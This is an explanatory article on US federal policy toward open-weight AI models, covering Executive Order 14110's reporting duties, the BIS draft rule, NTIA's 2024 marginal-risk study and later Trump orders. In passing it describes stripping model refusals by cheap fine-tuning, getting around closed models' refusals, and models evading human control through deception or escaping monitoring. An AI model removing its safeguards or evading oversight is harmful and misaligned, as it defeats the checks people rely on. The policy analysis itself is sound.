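# US federal policy on open-weight AI models, from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan and its implementation

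## What open-weight models are and which federal bodies set policy on them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The companies behind the best-known chatbots instead keep the parameters on their own servers, and customers send their questions there. Open weights became a distinct subject of US federal policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered a study of them in a broad executive order on AI. Under President Donald Trump, the aim shifted from studying these models to getting more American ones built.

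Almost all of this policy has come from the executive branch. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI, according to a Congressional Research Service summary that the blog The Weaker Party reposted in *From CRS* (2026). Presidents and agencies have used their existing powers, which differ considerably in what they can compel anyone to do.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

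A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model uses in those steps. Their values come from training on large amounts of data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Anyone with the weights file, suitable hardware and standard software can run the model.

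The *Background* chapter of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 report to the president on open weights begins with customization. Users can fine-tune a published model, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without new data, they can also store the weights at lower precision (quantization), remove some of them (pruning) or merge several models into one. All of these methods take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

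Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as trained refusals, that are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anyone who does this can then share the altered copy. Some users also get around closed models' refusals, either with carefully worded prompts or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's service. But the developer of a closed model can also filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and these controls don't carry over to a model that people download.

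Publication is also very hard to undo. The developer cannot see who is running the model or cut anyone off. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to switch off.

Thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged policymakers to support open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers',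 and that open models allow many teams to find and fix flaws.

That last point comes from the history of open-source software and only partly applies to open-weight models. People install a security patch because the flaw threatens them. But someone who wants to use a model to break into computers has no reason to install a version with better refusals, and the old copy keeps working.

A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model privately, without sending patient or client records to an outside company, but that privacy also keeps outsiders from seeing misuse. The Department of Energy explains in *About Genesis-Science-1*, a page about a planned open model for science, that its national laboratories may need to preserve one version of a model for years and work without depending on an outside service. The department adds that the institution running the model must then supply its own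 permissions, audit logs and other controls.

How final a release is in practice depends partly on the model's size. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while the largest need specialized hardware. NTIA noted that heavily used or very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal tools such as takedown requests can be applied. This limits who can use the weights at scale, but it doesn't retrieve copies already downloaded, and the limit weakens as hardware improves.

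A restriction works best before a model's weights are published, but most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore appear only after the model's release. Developers could fill some of that gap by testing models before release, but such testing has been limited so far. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that one met all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, while most met none.

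### Open weights, open source and hosted access

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reserves the term for models whose components are all available to download, modify and deploy, and places open-weight models between those and proprietary ones. A fully open release would include the training code, training data and documentation as well as the weights. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter the model but cannot repeat the training or check what went into it.

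Some developers publish weights under licenses that forbid certain uses or limit redistribution. NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce, which is unsurprising because the developer cannot see the users.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, likewise treats release as a gradient. At the closed end, a developer keeps a model entirely in-house. The next step is hosted access, where outsiders use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. They get the outputs and sometimes a way to fine-tune the model, while the developer keeps the weights, sees the traffic and can withdraw the service. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems before each stage. Publishing the weights is more open than these options,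 and the most open option is to publish everything.

Hosted access lies between secrecy and open release, but the policy debate counts hosted models as closed because the weights never leave the developer. A developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall weights once it has released them.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and they generally trail the best American closed models by some months. American policy can therefore change what American developers publish, but it has much less effect on which models are available to download.

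### The instruments and their legal force

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* says a valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it. But to impose duties on a private company, the president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. In Executive Order 14110, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act when he told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Elsewhere in the order, he could only start a rulemaking, directing the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models.

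Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. A later president can generally revoke any earlier order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains, and some policies have been repeatedly reversed over decades. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

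Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. It was one of 78 actions listed in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation left room for some of the work agencies had already done under the order to survive. Trump told two White House advisers to review everything done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

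An agency rule lasts longer and, where a statute gives the agency the power to regulate, binds companies directly, with penalties for violations. The agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons before issuing a rule, and go through much the same process to repeal it. Congress exempted export-control rules from most of this process, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes them, can issue and repeal them faster. Exporters need a license to send controlled goods or technology abroad, and exporting without one can bring fines or prison. Export licensing is the strictest of these tools, but its large exception for published technology makes it awkward to apply to open weights.

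The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidelines for developers. The government's newest arrangement for testing advanced models is also voluntary. Trump set it up in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the testing provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order.

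Officials previewed the testing framework to companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt open models, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the finished text was still unpublished in September. Outsiders have little recourse because the order, like most, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

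A White House plan has even less legal force. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets out aims that agencies pursue with their own powers and budgets. By December 2025, according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* (2025), agencies were publishing new AI strategies in response to the plan.

Federal agencies can attach conditions to contracts and grants, and these apply to any company or researcher who accepts the money, including those the government has no power to regulate. For example, Executive Order 14110 directed the White House science office to write a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. It then directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

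Federal purchasing terms can miss open-weight models, because an agency that downloads a free model may have no seller to accept them. Government spending can, however, help create new models, which a prohibition cannot do. Hedlin wants the government to go much further and promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

Nearly all of these tools apply to a developer before release, or to a seller or grantee who has agreed to conditions. After the weights are released, the government must rely mostly on criminal law, applied to users. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

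Congress could change all this by statute, and industry is lobbying to influence any such law. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Which body does what

Three of the bodies below belong to the Commerce Department, which did most of the early work on open weights. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests AI models, including foreign ones. In July 2026, it and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which assesses an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

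Executive Order 14409 shifted some responsibility to the security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" for the voluntary testing. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security lead the design of the framework, and NIST has a consulting role.

| Body | Role in policy on open-weight models | Main tools |
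|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president and coordinates AI plans | Plans, advice |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Tells agencies how to buy and use AI | Memoranda that bind agencies |
| NTIA (Commerce) | Studied open weights in 2024 | Reports, recommendations |
| BIS (Commerce) | Runs export controls | Rules, licenses |
| NIST and CAISI (Commerce) | Write guidance and test models | Voluntary guidance, evaluations |
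| General Services Administration (GSA) | Arranges contracts that many agencies buy through | Contract terms |
| Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) | Buys and runs models for military use | Contracts, internal policy |
| Department of Energy | Sponsors open models for science | Laboratories, computing, partnerships |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Pays for research and gives researchers access to computing | Grants, shared computing |
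| National Security Agency (part of Defense) | Decides which models are covered frontier models | Classified benchmarks |

None of these bodies is in charge of open weights. OSTP comes closest to being a coordinator, but it has almost no power to bind anyone. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) reported in August that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, and that OSTP still owed an AI plan.

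### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes the study of open weights.
- **30 July 2024:** NTIA publishes the study and finds too little evidence to justify restricting weights.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American AI leadership.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House releases the AI Action Plan.
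- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary testing of advanced models.
- **23 July 2026:** CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute publish their assessment of Kimi K3.
- **4 August 2026:** White House officials tell companies that the testing framework exempts open models for now.
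- **7 August 2026:** The Department of Energy (2026) launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative.
- **2 December 2026:** Dille reports the Business Software Alliance's appeal to lawmakers.

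## Reporting duties for large models under Executive Order 14110

The main demand Executive Order 14110 made on developers was in section 4.2, which required anyone training a large enough model to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the weights and the results of safety tests. This duty applied whether or not a company planned to publish its weights. Section 4.6 set up the department's study of open weights.

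### Which models the order covered

Section 3(k) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model by five features. The model is trained on broad data and generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw data without people labeling each example, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples of such tasks in the order are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

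The definition's clause on easy modification was especially important for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it. A model that refused every question about pathogens still met the definition if a little further training would make it answer them well. The definition also covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so a company could not avoid the reporting duty by adding refusals or filters.

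The parameter floor excluded a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, however capable it was. Nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, so section 4.2 covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and used the amount of computation as the trigger for reporting.

### What companies had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry, and demand information from it, for the sake of national defense. The duty applied to companies that were developing these models or had shown an intent to do so. They had to report on:

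- **Training:** any current or planned work on such a model, including how the company protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Red-team results:** how the model did when testers deliberately tried to find flaws and dangerous abilities in it, and what the company had done in response.

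NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster (a group of linked machines used to train models) also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

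### The thresholds

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the size thresholds for reporting and to update them regularly. It also set interim thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau responsible for this work, proposed keeping most of them.

| What triggers a report | Interim figure in the order | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
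| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The same, through a separate survey |
| A computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. These models learn from sequences such as DNA and proteins, and a fairly small one could be dangerous in a way that a chatbot of the same size would not be.

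The cluster threshold follows from the model threshold. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs often reach about 40% of the maximum, so training would take about a month. The government would therefore learn of any single cluster that could train a reportable model in a matter of weeks.

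The amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for a model's danger, but it is useful because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

### The rule BIS proposed

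On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Because the survey gathered information only once and Biden had asked for it "on an ongoing basis", BIS proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

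Under the rule, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the order's topics, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

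BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which is little work for companies of that size.

The draft rule defined "training" to include fine-tuning as well as initial training, so a developer couldn't leave out the later stages. But the reporting duty applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. On the plain reading, someone who downloaded a huge open-weight model and fine-tuned it with a tiny fraction of that computation would have had nothing to report, even if the purpose was to strip out its refusals. The rule also covered only American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and people located in the United States, so it generally excluded developers working in China.

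Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. A November 2024 copy of AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had not issued a final rule by February 2026.

### A developer who means to publish

The first heading of the reporting duty suits an American company that trains a model above the threshold and intends to publish the weights, because the government learns of the model months before anyone can download it. Security during training matters at least as much as it does for a closed model, because if an attacker tampers with the weights, every later user downloads the altered version.

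Reports on how a company protects a model's weights are useful until release, because someone could steal the model before the company has finished testing it or decided whether to publish it. Once the weights are public, there is nothing left to protect, and reporting who possesses them is no longer useful.

Red-team results stay useful for longer. If officials know that a published model is good at finding software flaws, they can warn the people who defend vulnerable systems, even though they cannot recall the model. But the results that matter are those for the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The order required companies to report test results and describe their safety measures, but did not specifically require results for the model with those measures removed. BIS could have asked for them, because its list of topics was open-ended.

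The proposed schedule could also have allowed a company to publish a model's weights before BIS received its test results. A company might notify BIS on 15 April that it was training a model and answer the first round of questions in mid-May, before it had any test results. It could then finish the model at the end of May and publish the weights in mid-June. Its next notification would be due on 15 July, and it would have 30 days to answer the new questions that followed. BIS might therefore not receive the test results until mid-August, about two months after the weights became public.

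Even if a company reported promptly, the reporting duty gave the government no power to stop it from releasing the model. The duty set no waiting period, required no particular test result and included no approval step. A company could report that its model gave real help with biological weapons and publish the weights the next day without breaching the duty. To prevent that, the government would have needed some other power, such as an export control on weights.

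The public would also have learned little from the reports. BIS promised to keep everything it received confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defense. A hospital or software company adding its own safeguards to an open-weight model would not have seen the test results unless the developer published them.

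### Which open models came near the threshold

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so the formula and the proposed rule use the same unit.

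Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38% of the threshold. To reach it, Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens. This model, among the largest open-weight models of its day, did not trigger the reporting duty by itself, though Meta could still have owed reports on its clusters or on a larger model it was planning.

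The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token, and those are the ones that count here. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Even wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, still below the threshold. The formula is rough and leaves out failed runs and some later training, but no plausible correction would raise the estimate thirtyfold.

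BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold. That count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that since Kaplan wrote only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

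Kaplan credits better algorithms, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to the article, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds.

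If developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability, a fixed threshold first set at the frontier will eventually miss models well beyond that original level of ability. Commerce would have had to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same capabilities. BIS seems to have expected the opposite, since it predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as the technology advanced and suggested that updates might limit how many had to report.

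To cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, Commerce would have had to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Many more developers would then have had to report, most of them for models that pose no unusual danger. Kaplan prefers to assess what finished models can do, including their ability to escape monitoring, and their role in building new AI systems. The voluntary federal testing of 2026 likewise uses a benchmark of hacking ability. Such tests track danger better than compute does, but they can't be run until a model exists. A compute threshold can still give the government notice of a very large training run before it begins, though most of the models in question may never come near the threshold.

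### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

The Defense Production Act was an unusual basis for these reporting duties. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president make sure industry supplied what the military needed. The objection to Biden's use of it is that a chatbot's ability to explain a pathogen has little to do with industrial supply. If the act covers that, it is hard to name a widely used technology it does not cover, and a president could use it to create a permanent reporting system without a vote in Congress.

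BIS answered in the Federal Register notice by citing section 705 of the act, which lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, and expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS already ran such surveys in other industries. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, how reliable those models were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS also argued that the government needed to know about dangerous capabilities to decide what defenses to invest in, since hostile states or terrorists might use the same models.

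The reply is convincing for the January 2024 survey, because Section 705 is broad and asking companies questions is much milder than ordering them to produce something. It is less convincing for a quarterly duty with no end date, which looks more like supervision than a study. The point about hostile users is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because an enemy can download them. But it would also justify questions about almost any product an enemy might buy, which is the objectors' complaint. The order was revoked before a court could rule on the question.

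### The revocation and what it ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through a single line, section 2(ggg), of Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025).

The revocation had a limited legal effect on the reporting duty. Biden's order had bound companies only indirectly, by telling the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, which BIS had done through the survey. The revocation withdrew that instruction, but there was no regulation to repeal because the quarterly duty existed only in a draft rule, which was not binding. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under the old order that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Where that would take time, they were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. These instructions discouraged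 officials from pursuing the reporting rule.

The revocation did not change the statute. Section 4 of Executive Order 14148 preserves the powers Congress has given agencies, and Trump left in place the 2012 order through which BIS received its authority to survey industry. BIS could have sent AI developers another questionnaire that spring, but the new president did not want the answers.

Section 4.2 also called for cloud companies to report on foreign customers training large models. This planned requirement rested on a different law, which gives presidents economic powers during a national emergency. Barack Obama declared the relevant emergency over hacking in 2015, and the Trump administration confirmed in a March 2025 letter to Congress that it remained in effect. A later administration could revive the rule without declaring a new emergency.

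## The Commerce Department's 2024 study of open weights

Under the reporting duty, officials would have learned about a large model before its release, but the duty did not settle whether they should ever stop a developer from publishing the weights. Biden gave that question to the Commerce Department in section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110. The Secretary of Commerce, working through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, had to ask companies, academics, civil society groups and others about the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The Secretary then had to send the president a report with policy recommendations.

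NTIA mostly works on broadband and radio spectrum. It has no regulatory authority, as CIO Dive pointed out when the study began, so Congress or another agency would have had to impose any restriction it proposed.

### The request for comment

NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 and accepted comments for 30 days after the notice appeared in the Federal Register (NTIA 2024). A summary by the law firm Cooley on JD Supra lists nine main questions. NTIA asked how to define "open" and "widely available", how the risks of published weights compare with those of unpublished ones, and whether releasing other components alongside the weights would change that comparison. It also asked how to make plans for such models that would remain useful as the technology changed.

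The agency received 332 written comments (NTIA 2024). Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had submitted one of them, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to analyze all 332. In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, Ball reported an estimate of roughly 80% in favor of open models from both Gemini and another language model, Claude 3 Opus. Ball did not check the count by hand and suspected the true figure was nearer 70%.

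The supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, but also the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, did not ask for restrictions either. Almost all the organizations that asked for them were nonprofits focused on AI safety. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared the issue to earlier fights over encryption and argued that restrictions would fail to address the risks while slowing American innovation.

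Some comments took neither side. OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had their own copy of the weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not want export controls on models yet, but wanted the government to have them ready.

These comments are poor evidence of what the public thought. Aaronson's *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) counted about 52 questions in the request and found that most commenters answered only one or two. Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome. Aaronson also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The word "powerful" may have led some people to oppose it, but the gap between the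 poll and the comments is very large.

The endnotes of NTIA's final report quote dozens of commenters by name. Aaronson's main complaint, that NTIA ignored what it heard and left all details of the comments out of the report, is therefore overstated. But NTIA did not publish a tally of commenters' positions.

### Marginal risk as a test

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. It looked for marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what people could already do by other means. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, had described this approach during the consultation, according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models*. Most commenters who addressed the approach agreed with it.

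To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater than the risk from each of these:

- closed models of the same class
- smaller AI models, and technology other than AI, such as search engines
- open-weight models that anyone can already download.

The comparison with existing open-weight models matters most when the government considers restricting a release, because a restriction cannot remove the models people already have.

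The test keeps officials from blaming open weights for harms that a search engine makes just as easy. But it could also excuse the release of many models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the total increase in risk can become large. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

### What NTIA found

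The clearest added harm was synthetic sexual imagery. People were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Making convincing fakes had once taken skill and time, but now it took only a set of pictures to fine-tune a model. Closed services can more easily block requests for such images. NTIA concluded that open models posed a greater risk than both closed models and older technology, partly because the volume of material could overwhelm police and platforms.

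Yet most of these image models fell outside the study, because NTIA read the order's size requirement as a minimum of 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the misused models, has 860 million. A restriction written for dual-use foundation models would therefore not have covered most of the models behind the best-documented harm.

On biological and chemical weapons, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help than they could find on the internet. In an endnote, it cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system that predicts protein shapes, as a counterpoint. NTIA added that information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

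The evidence for that finding was thin. The Johns Hopkins center told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had tested models deliberately trained on relevant data, such as virology papers. It also gave an example of how quickly a developer's precautions can be undone. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans.

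NTIA was similarly unsure how open weights would affect cyberattacks. Researchers had removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal login details. But attackers already had good free tools, and some would not bother to learn new ones. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing, where attackers trick people into giving up passwords. Open models could also help defenders, who can run them privately on sensitive security data.

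The benefits were easiest to show in research. Academics and nonprofits that could not afford to train a large model had used open ones to study how models work inside, how to find their flaws and how to train them to behave better, but they often lacked the computing power and data to take full advantage.

NTIA expected open weights to help firms that build products on top of models, but not to reduce the largest companies' control of the most advanced ones. Meta alone planned to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data for researchers, was $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA also worried that a large number of open models could make the market look more competitive than it was.

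The geopolitical analysis is now the most outdated part of the study. In 2024 many American open models were better than most closed models built abroad, so NTIA feared that publishing them would save rival countries the cost of training their own and undercut American controls on chip exports. Leading Chinese labs had already borrowed the design of Meta's Llama models. But countries that adopted American open models might also rely less on Chinese ones. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, which makes the adoption argument more pressing and helping rivals less of a concern.

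NTIA would not say whether open weights did more good than harm, either overall or within any one of these areas.

### Working one risk through the test

Suppose officials want to know whether a new open-weight model would help people make a biological weapon. They could recruit 400 biology graduates, split them into four equal groups and give everyone a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills. The numbers are invented.

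| What the group may use | People who succeed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 10 |
| The best open-weight model already available | 14 |
| The best closed model, including attempts to get around its refusals | 18 |
| The new model, with its refusals removed | 20 |

NTIA's test requires the new model to beat every alternative. It doubles the success rate compared with a search engine, but it beats the closed model by only two people in 100, which could easily be chance. If 45 people had succeeded with the new model, its margin over the closed model would be 27, and officials would have real evidence of marginal risk.

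Even the small margin could grow if the alternatives change. If the closed model's developer fixed the weakness that people used to get around its refusals, its score might fall to 11. The new model's margin would then be six, measured against the older open model. Nobody can make a similar fix to weights that people have already downloaded, so a test on release day may understate the risk of publishing them.

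An appendix by NTIA gives an example of how officials might get from evidence to a decision. They would ask how much training a person needs to make a certain weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. Their answers would lead them to a cell in a grid of possible responses. "Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of a certain class, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the customization of closed models.

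| Where a person can get the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
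| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA meant the grid as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists. The grid does not fit well with the marginal-risk test, though, because its columns show whom AI enables to make a weapon but not whether an open model helps them more than a closed one. Officials would need an experiment like the one above to decide whether restricting the weights would achieve anything.

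### Restrict, monitor or promote

One of the three policies NTIA considered was to restrict the publication of some weights through bans, export controls, licenses or compulsory release in stages. This might keep dangerous biological models from would-be weapon makers and stop rival states from building on the most advanced American work. But it would also hamper outside safety research and could drive investment abroad, while other countries remained free to publish. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, since some courts have protected the sharing of software code. NTIA did not resolve that question.

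At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or help them with subsidies and favorable purchasing rules. This would burden developers least and give small firms and academics more models to work with. NTIA objected that officials would then understand less about emerging dangers and have fewer ways to respond. If a published model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign government to an amateur could use the model.

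NTIA chose to monitor the models and prepare to act. It acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive for the government and would burden companies, especially small ones, and that forced disclosures could expose trade secrets. If done badly, monitoring could waste money without reducing the risks much. But it would preserve the benefits of open models while the government hired people who understood them. A ban would also have removed some of the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified, because so much research depends on open models.

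In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described the recommendations as supporting wide availability. In the report itself, it concluded more guardedly that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The recommended cycle starts with closed models. Open models will probably match the capabilities of today's closed models within months or years, so NTIA wanted the US AI Safety Institute and independent researchers to test the leading closed models. It wanted audits to be compulsory where the law allowed. Some open models would also be tested before release, with the results made public where possible. For each risk, officials would track at least one indicator, set a threshold for it and keep a list of possible responses.

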